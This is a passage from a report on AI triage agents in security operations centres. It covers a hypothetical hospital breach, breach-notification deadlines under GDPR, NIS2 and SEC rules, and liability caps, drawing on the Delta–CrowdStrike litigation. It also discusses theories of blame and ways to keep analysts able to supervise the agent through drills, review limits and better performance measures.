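| GDPR Article 33, controller | Hospital tells the data protection authority | Hospital becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours where feasible | Saturday 10:30 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Parent company tells investors | Company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | The next Thursday, if it decides on Friday |

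The GDPR does not require notification of breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk, but stolen patient records would not qualify for this exception. An organisation that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so an organisation should check whether that change has become law. NIS2 also requires a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification.

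Managed security providers fall under NIS2 themselves, so the provider may have to file its own report with the authorities if the incident is significant for its service. The model company probably doesn't have to report anything, since the intruder never touched its systems.

### When an organisation is "aware"

Under two of the three laws, reporting deadlines run from awareness of the incident, but an agent suspected the theft almost 11 hours before the hospital heard of it. If the deadline had run from the agent's suspicion, the early warning would have been due on Wednesday at 23:40.

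The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under its breach notification guidelines (EDPB, 2022), a controller is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly before it is considered aware. A 2024 Commission regulation applies the same test to managed security providers under NIS2.

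The test is open to dispute. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a reply to the Board's consultation, Tavares called "aware" "a bit vague" and asked whether a controller needs evidence of when it became aware or can simply state the time in the report.

The guidelines don't discuss AI agents, so what follows is inference from their wording. An unread escalation probably doesn't make anyone aware. At the invented SOC from the earlier sections, even alerts that the agent scored at 0.9 or more were real only about a quarter of the time, which is good reason to investigate but well short of reasonable certainty. If the unread file contained direct proof, such as a log of patient records arriving at a known criminal server, it would be harder to argue that nobody was aware.

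Letting an agent isolate machines does not necessarily show that an organisation considers the agent's verdicts reliable. By the earlier calculation, isolating a laptop is worthwhile at a 9% chance of attack, so the organisation may allow it on a fairly weak suspicion. A lawyer for the patients could argue more convincingly that the permission shows confidence in the verdicts if the organisation requires near-certainty before the agent may act.

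Leaving escalations unread is still risky. Controllers must have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the Board says in earlier guidelines (EDPB, 2021) that controllers and processors should first be able to recognise a breach. A regulator could accept that the hospital became aware on Wednesday at 10:30 and still penalise someone for leaving the case in a queue for 8 hours and 40 minutes.

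Under the Board's guidelines, a controller in principle becomes aware of a breach when its processor informs it, so the hospital's 72 hours began with the phone call, half an hour after the provider's analyst was certain. The provider must inform the hospital "without undue delay", but that phrase sets no fixed deadline, so the contract should set one, such as two hours from confirmation.

Once the hospital is aware, it can't wait until it understands the damage. An article on JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, interprets the 2021 guidelines as leaving little chance of delaying for a risk assessment. The simplest protection is to record when the agent flagged the case, when a person opened it, when they became reasonably certain, and what convinced them.

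Under the SEC rule, by contrast, the four-day period starts when the company itself decides that the incident is material, so an agent's flag can't start it. But the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, and an ignored escalation would make it harder to show that it did.

### Who pays

Suppose the shutdown and repairs cost the hospital €3 million, and it pays the provider €400,000 a year. If their contract caps liability at a year's fees, the hospital can recover at most about 13% of its loss. It would also have to show that the provider broke the contract, which is difficult if the provider promised only to monitor the network, not to catch every attack.

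Published terms follow this pattern. In its standard terms, widely quoted after its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike gives no warranty that its products are error-free. It also warns that they aren't fault-tolerant or intended for uses where a failure could cause death or injury, which matters for a hospital. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 made the customer responsible for checking the accuracy of the model's output, and limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under such terms, the hospital's provider could recover little from the model company, although large customers can negotiate better terms.

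Delta Air Lines is disputing how far a contract can limit a security vendor's liability. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and puts the airline's losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers say the contract caps any liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of those losses.

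In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss Delta's lawsuit. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta can pursue much of the suit and try to prove gross negligence. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stresses that the judge threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and reads the ruling as suggesting that the contract will cap any damages. Accounts conflict on whether part of the fraud claim survived. The judge decided only that Delta may try to prove the remaining claims. The two sides are still exchanging evidence, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its financial filings, and the companies' suits against each other were both pending as of June 2026.

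A liability cap may not protect a company that was grossly negligent. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike sent out the update without minimal testing or a staged release. A customer would find it much harder to prove gross negligence over one wrongly closed alert, since every triage agent misses some attacks. The hospital's better argument is that the provider switched on a rule for closing alerts without replaying any attacks against it.

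People outside the contract have claims too, and the outage shows how slowly these get settled:

| Who sought money or was under scrutiny | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Delta, by the US Department of Transportation | The department classed the disruption as "controllable" by the airline, then closed its investigation |
| Delta's passengers, against Delta | A federal judge let some claims proceed in January 2026 |
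| Airline passengers, against CrowdStrike | A court dismissed their class action in June 2025, and in September 2026 a passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear a case |
| United Airlines, from its cyber insurer | The insurer denies that it owes anything, because others have already compensated United |

The classification comes from the encyclopaedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, and Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, report on the progress of the passengers' claims, and Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* covers the insurance dispute. In its statement on the dismissal, CrowdStrike says the court found that federal airline law overrode the passengers' claims. The dismissal would therefore not help the hospital's provider.

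A liability cap in the hospital's contract with its provider doesn't bind patients. Under the GDPR, they can seek compensation from the hospital, and from the provider if it broke its own duties as a processor or ignored the hospital's instructions. A new EU directive on product liability covers defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury without proving fault, but it doesn't cover a hospital's business losses.

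### Who deserves blame

The record of the March approval contains one person's name, and a journalist looking for someone to blame would find it quickly. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to a failure in an automated system may be blamed for it, even if she had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

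Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

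The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar course. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot wrongly raised the nose. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

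Elish notes that, in certification, regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. A security vendor can produce the same result by stating in its manual that the product is "designed for use with analyst review". Every attack the product misses then counts as a failure of review, even at a SOC where review is impossible.

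The pattern isn't universal, as Elish acknowledges. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known, and months of inquiry had established the cause before the story became public. The chief executive of 3CX likewise publicly answered for his company's dismissal of the alerts about its app. Elish writes about how the public perceives blame and leaves legal liability aside, but perception can have consequences. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, attention soon moved to the safety driver, although Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and the car's own emergency braking was disabled. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

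Protecting the analyst from unfair blame leaves open who should be blamed. In a 1980 paper on public officials, Dennis Thompson wrote that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applies it to software and lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' ownership of their products without liability for them.

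Several people had a part in the hospital case. An engineer proposed the rule, the analyst approved it, the SOC manager gave it no expiry date, the IT team changed programs without telling anyone, and the hospital's directors never asked what the agent could close. Each can blame the others, much as CRN reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems while Delta blames the update. Thompson thought each official should answer for what he or she personally did or failed to do, and that works here too. The manager is more responsible than the analyst because he could have fixed every such rule at once.

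Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict or control its behaviour. Unlike in cases of many hands, where there are too many candidates for blame, there may therefore be nobody it would be fair to blame for some of the machine's actions.

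The gap doesn't arise in the hospital case, because the agent did exactly what a rule written and approved by people allowed. A gap would seem more plausible if the agent had closed the alert through a strange inference that no test had revealed. But Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. People can also be responsible for a particular miss without having predicted it. A provider that deploys an agent knowing that it misses 3% of attacks has chosen to take that risk, and can deserve blame for taking it without checks.

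Matthias's worry still partly applies. If the provider had tested the agent well, sampled its closures and kept its rules up to date, some attacks would still get through, and it might be unfair to call anyone culpable for them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate culpability from the duty to give an account of what happened and the duty to prevent it from happening again. The provider would owe the hospital both duties even if nobody had behaved badly.

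### Whether a person in the loop settles it

Security companies often point to the presence of a human to settle who is responsible. Leehealey, an executive at the agent platform Strike48, quotes the head of a managed provider as saying that decisions in security operations carry accountability that "cannot be transferred". This is largely true of legal duties, since the hospital has to give notice no matter whom it hires, but it is not true of financial losses, which contracts routinely transfer. Blame depends on whether the person could really have decided otherwise, which requires time, information and the power to refuse.

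Suppose the analyst who approved the rule had 25 such requests that afternoon as well as her usual cases, and spent four minutes on this one. The request listed 30 past alerts, all harmless. By the rule of three, that sample could show only that attacks caused fewer than about 10% of such alerts. Nobody had replayed an attack against the rule, and the form left out the fact that the rule would never expire. She could have rejected the request, but she would have had to justify that in writing to a manager who had set her a target for reducing alerts.

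The analyst who approved the rule had too little time, poor information and little real power to refuse. She may still deserve some criticism, because a trained analyst should know that 30 alerts is a small sample. Most of the blame would be hers if she had approved the rule despite having an hour to review it, a replay in which the agent closed two staged attacks, and a manager who backed refusals.

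Broader claims of supervision fail the same three conditions. If the invented SOC said that its six analysts "oversee" all 9,870 daily closures, they would have 13 seconds for each one, even if they did nothing else in their six productive hours each. Automation bias would weaken these reviews further. Article 26 of the AI Act covers competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

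The hospital and its provider can settle much of this in advance by naming one role for every decision, setting and handoff, and checking that whoever holds the role has the time, information and power it needs. A completed version for the hospital might look like this:

| Decision, setting or handoff | Role that answers for it | Check or backup |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do without a person | Hospital's head of security | Hospital's board approves it each year |
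| Pass mark and test attacks | Provider's SOC manager | Hospital's head of security sees all the results |
| Change of model, prompt or tool | Provider's agent engineer | SOC manager approves after a retest |
| Escalation threshold and number of analysts | Provider's SOC manager | Hospital's head of security reviews them quarterly |
| New closing rule or exclusion | Provider's senior analyst | Attack replay first; expires after 90 days |
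| News of a change to hospital systems | Hospital's IT manager | Provider's detection engineer confirms receipt and reviews affected rules |
| Agent's closures of familiar alerts | Provider's SOC manager | Quality analyst checks a sample and plants attacks |
| Closures involving administrators or servers | Provider's duty analyst | Shift lead reviews a sample |
| Handoff from agent to analyst | Provider's shift lead | Timer calls a second analyst, then the SOC manager |
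| Isolating a ward computer or server | Hospital's duty IT manager | Hospital's head of security, by phone |
| Telling the hospital about a breach | Provider's shift lead | Two-hour limit; SOC manager if the shift lead is busy |
| Recording when the hospital became aware | Hospital's incident manager | Data protection officer checks the time and the reason |
| GDPR notification | Hospital's privacy manager | Hospital's lawyer |
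| NIS2 early warning and notification | Hospital's head of security | Hospital's incident manager |
| Deciding whether the incident is material under the SEC rule | Parent company's chief legal officer | Chief financial officer |
| Keeping logs, prompts and versions | Provider's SIEM engineer | Hospital's auditor requests a random case twice a year |
| Stopping the agent | Provider's duty analyst, without asking permission | SOC manager decides when to restart it |
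| Tracing a missed attack | Investigator from outside the shift | Hospital's head of security receives the full record |

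## Keeping analysts able to supervise

Most of the checks that the hospital and its provider assign to people need someone who can investigate an alert without the agent. The senior analyst has to judge a closing rule, the quality analyst has to recognise a wrong closure, and the duty analyst has to carry on after stopping the agent. Analysts have usually learned to investigate as juniors, by working through thousands of the routine alerts that agents now handle.

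In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and warns that experienced people may lose skills they no longer use, while newcomers may never acquire them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises the danger to newcomers in security work, with the plausible prediction that automating ticket triage and log analysis could remove the training ground for future senior staff.

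### Knowledge that analysts rarely write down

Two papers from WOSOC, a February 2026 workshop on SOC operations, report fieldwork in which researchers took jobs in SOCs to study what analysts know. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes how two graduate students worked remotely in a company's SOC for six months. The students handled alerts for a month before taking on other duties, and often had to ask the team whether an alert was safe to close or how to write a search. The information they needed was scattered across several systems, and sometimes only the affected user could supply it.

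The students then built tools with the analysts, including a language-model assistant that writes searches. The assistant needed documents describing how the team investigated, so the analysts had to write down their procedures for the first time. They were happy to talk about these procedures but kept putting off the writing until the SOC director required it. A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. The study shows how much effort it took to record unwritten knowledge at one company, but not how well the tools worked or whether other SOCs would have the same trouble.

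The other paper, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, comes from a university SOC that employs students as tier-1 analysts. Researchers worked there as entry-level analysts and built a triage agent. They investigated eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which method came first.

| Order | Total time by hand | Total time with the agent | Time saved |
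|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 64 min | 28 min | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 42 min | 40 min | 4% |
| All 8 tickets | 105 min | 68 min | 36% |

The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, slightly more than its own times imply. Whichever method was used second on a ticket benefited from what the first had found. Counting only the first attempt at each ticket removes that advantage and gives averages of 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, though on different tickets. The researchers were also the test subjects and had built the tool themselves, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

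The analyst's ability to read raw traffic mattered in two tickets. In one, an alert reported a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent relied on the alert's name and the sender's poor reputation, called the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. In the other ticket, basic decoders couldn't read the contents of some network traffic, so the analyst had to work them out. Someone who had never read raw web traffic might not have known to ask for it in the first case, and would have been unable to work out the contents in the second.

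*It is Not Yet Another Tool* continues this project, with 14 months of fieldwork in total. The SOC has 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, each working 10 to 20 hours a week for a year or two. At 13 minutes per ticket, the average by hand in the test, a student working 15 hours a week could investigate more than 2,000 tickets in a 40-week year. If an agent handled those tickets alone, students would lose that practice.

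The researchers offered the agent only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, and only for the last four months. These analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The high reuse could mean that the agent was good or that the analysts had stopped checking its output. Because these analysts had learned the job without the agent, the results don't show how a beginner would do with it.

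*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the agent as an apprentice. An analyst corrects the agent as they work, software records the conversation, and a researcher in the SOC notes reasoning that people don't say aloud. Engineers then use both records to improve the agent, which should need fewer corrections over time.

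Most of this is still a plan. In a preliminary case study at a university SOC, the agent found relevant threat intelligence for eight of ten tickets. For the other two, it produced invented or irrelevant details, such as false internet addresses, which it then looked up and put in its reports. The prototype did not learn from corrections, and the researchers did not time the analysts' work. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou co-wrote the paper, and the SOC appears to be the same one as in the other two university papers, so the three are best treated as evidence from a single site.

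The plan also depends on analysts who can tell when the agent is wrong. If they correct it less often, the agent may have improved, or they may have got worse at spotting its mistakes. The SOC can't tell which from the number of corrections alone.

### What practitioners expect for junior jobs

In the Reddit data, 276 posts discussed the future of the work. Nath and colleagues report how many made each of these points:

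| Expectation or advice | Posts |
|---|---|
| Tier-1 work is the most exposed to replacement | 28 |
| Forensics, threat hunting and other advanced work will still need people | 20 |
| People will have to supervise the models and handle governance | 18 |
| Analysts must adapt, by learning to use AI and deepening their security knowledge | 11 |
| A person must remain accountable | 6 |

One poster predicted that AI could affect headcount by 15–20%. Another suggested that checking a model's output could become a tier-1 job. But Nath and colleagues point out that checking takes experience, which analysts used to gain from the entry-level work that models are taking over. The counts are small and record opinions, so we can't tell from them how many junior jobs have gone.

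Some posters would not miss the work, which one called "brain-dead" and another "button-clicking". Investigating the same false alarm over and over probably teaches an analyst very little. A SOC can therefore automate most routine alerts and still train its juniors, provided it chooses which alerts they investigate and gives them time to do it properly.

### Whether skills fade

No published study appears to measure whether SOC analysts get worse at unaided investigation after working with an agent. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues list the effect on analysts' long-term skills and judgement as a question for future research.

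The most direct evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

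| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. According to the review, the season, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could also explain the fall. If the later patients were younger, for instance, equally skilled doctors would have found fewer adenomas. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment could cover only factors the researchers had recorded.

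The review *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also advises caution in interpreting the finding, and found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial that includes doctors with different levels of experience.

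A SOC should take the Polish result as a reason to measure its own analysts, since their performance may not fall by the same amount. Spotting a growth on a live video is a different skill from deciding which log to search. The doctors were also experienced, so the study can't show what happens to people who train with AI from the start.

The shadow period is a good time to measure analysts' baseline accuracy, because they are still investigating without seeing the agent's verdicts. If they judge 90% of test cases correctly, the SOC needs about 200 verdicts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a later fall to 80%. Eight analysts doing two test cases a week would produce 208 verdicts in a quarter.

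### Practice without the agent

Those two cases a week can also serve as practice. The analyst gets the original alert and the search tools but not the agent's file, and compares her investigation with the agent's when she has finished. If each case takes 45 minutes, the median for a thorough investigation in Prophet Security's survey, eight analysts will spend 12 hours a week on them. The invented SOC's eight analysts have 240 productive hours a week and the escalated cases take 227.5, so the practice would use nearly all of the remaining 12.5 hours. The SOC would need at least one more analyst to cover holidays and the checks on closures.

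Beginners can practise on prepared cases. In *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026), 25 university students investigated staged attacks in five sessions without using any SOC tools. They received a ticket, a network diagram and a list of which files each employee was allowed to open. They had to ask for any further data, and in the first scenario they had to explain to a researcher why they wanted it. One sign of the attack in that scenario was that a user had opened files she wasn't allowed to see.

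The design separates knowledge of a particular tool, which analysts lose when they change jobs, from the lasting ability to decide what evidence to look for. A reviewer needs that ability in order to notice a search the agent never ran. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues report that students enjoyed the sessions and thought they would help their careers. The study had no comparison group trained in another way, so it can't show that the students became better analysts than they otherwise would have.

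Rotating analysts between review and investigation would give them practice on live alerts. At the invented SOC, juniors could investigate the 20 sampled closures from scratch each day, which would take at least five hours between them. A senior analyst should recheck some of these closures, because a beginner will recognise fewer missed attacks. The evidence for rotation is indirect. The field researchers learned the work by doing it, and Nath and colleagues cite earlier research that security expertise builds up through hands-on experience, but neither source compares analysts who rotate with analysts who only review.

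Drills without the agent's verdicts let analysts practise choosing which alerts to open. They have to choose because six analysts, at 15 minutes an alert, can investigate only about 144 a day, or 1.4% of the invented SOC's total. The SOC can limit a drill to one type of alert for half a day. It should keep the agent running with its verdicts hidden, so that a critical case still pages someone. Bainbridge's argument supports such drills, but nobody seems to have measured how often a SOC needs them.

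### Limits on reviews and credit for disagreement

The evidence for limiting reviews per shift is somewhat better. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and in the Cloud Security Alliance's, participants investigated the second alert less completely than the first. A SOC can't work out where to set the limit from either result, because approving a command takes only seconds and the other experiment covered only two alerts.

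A SOC can find its own limit on cases per analyst by planting wrong verdicts at different points in the shift and comparing how often analysts catch them. Suppose analysts catch 80% in their first 16 cases and 50% in their last 8. Limiting each analyst to 16 cases would keep the catch rate at 80%, but the invented SOC would need eight or nine analysts on duty instead of five or six. If the decline comes from repetition rather than general tiredness, giving analysts other work between batches of reviews might maintain that rate with fewer people.

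Analysts also need to know that disagreeing with the agent won't count against them. The evidence for this is also indirect. The annotation experiment mentioned earlier suggests that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort, and a manager who questions every override adds to that effort.

The SOC should credit analysts who disagree with the agent for good reasons, even if the agent turns out to be right. An analyst who reopens a case because its only supporting search covered the wrong hour has done her job, whatever the corrected search finds. A second analyst can judge her reasons from the file without knowing the outcome. The SOC should not credit every disagreement, because analysts could then earn credit by objecting at random.

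### What cases per hour rewards

Managers often want a simple measure of productivity, such as cases closed per hour. Suppose two analysts at the invented SOC each review 480 cases in a month, and each set includes five attacks that the agent wrongly called harmless.

| | Quick reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 5 min | 15 min |
| Cases closed per hour | 12 | 4 |
| Attacks caught, of 5 | 2 | 4 |
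| Cost of review time, at $100 an hour | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Loss from missed attacks, at $50,000 each | $150,000 | $50,000 |

The quick reviewer looks three times as productive but costs the organisation $92,000 more. The measure would also have penalised the analyst who questioned the agent's SQL injection verdict, because accepting it would have been faster.

Speed does matter when the team can't finish its queue. If 1,440 cases were waiting, including 15 such attacks, the quick reviewer could read them all in 120 hours and catch 6. In the same time, the careful reviewer would read 480 and catch 4. But the SOC manager should make this trade-off between speed and care openly, through decisions about staffing and the escalation threshold. An individual target for cases per hour leaves each analyst to make it alone and hides the result.

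Several other measures would serve the SOC better:

| Measure | What it encourages | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong verdicts caught | Checking the evidence | The planted errors may be too obvious |
| Planted correct verdicts accepted | Agreeing when the agent is right | Analysts can score well by accepting everything |
| Accuracy without the agent, against the baseline | Keeping up investigative skill | New staff change the average |
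| Disagreements that a second analyst finds justified | Speaking up with reasons | The number falls if the agent improves |
| Waiting time for urgent cases, for the whole team | Enough staff and sensible priorities | A short wait may mean hasty reviews |

The first two measures have to go together, since an analyst could score perfectly on either one by always disagreeing or always agreeing.

Monthly results for one person are too noisy to use in a pay review. If the SOC plants ten errors a month, an analyst who catches 80% of them in the long run will, by chance, catch six or fewer in about one month in eight. The SOC can track the team's results monthly and each analyst's over a year, and use a poor result first to decide what the analyst should practise.
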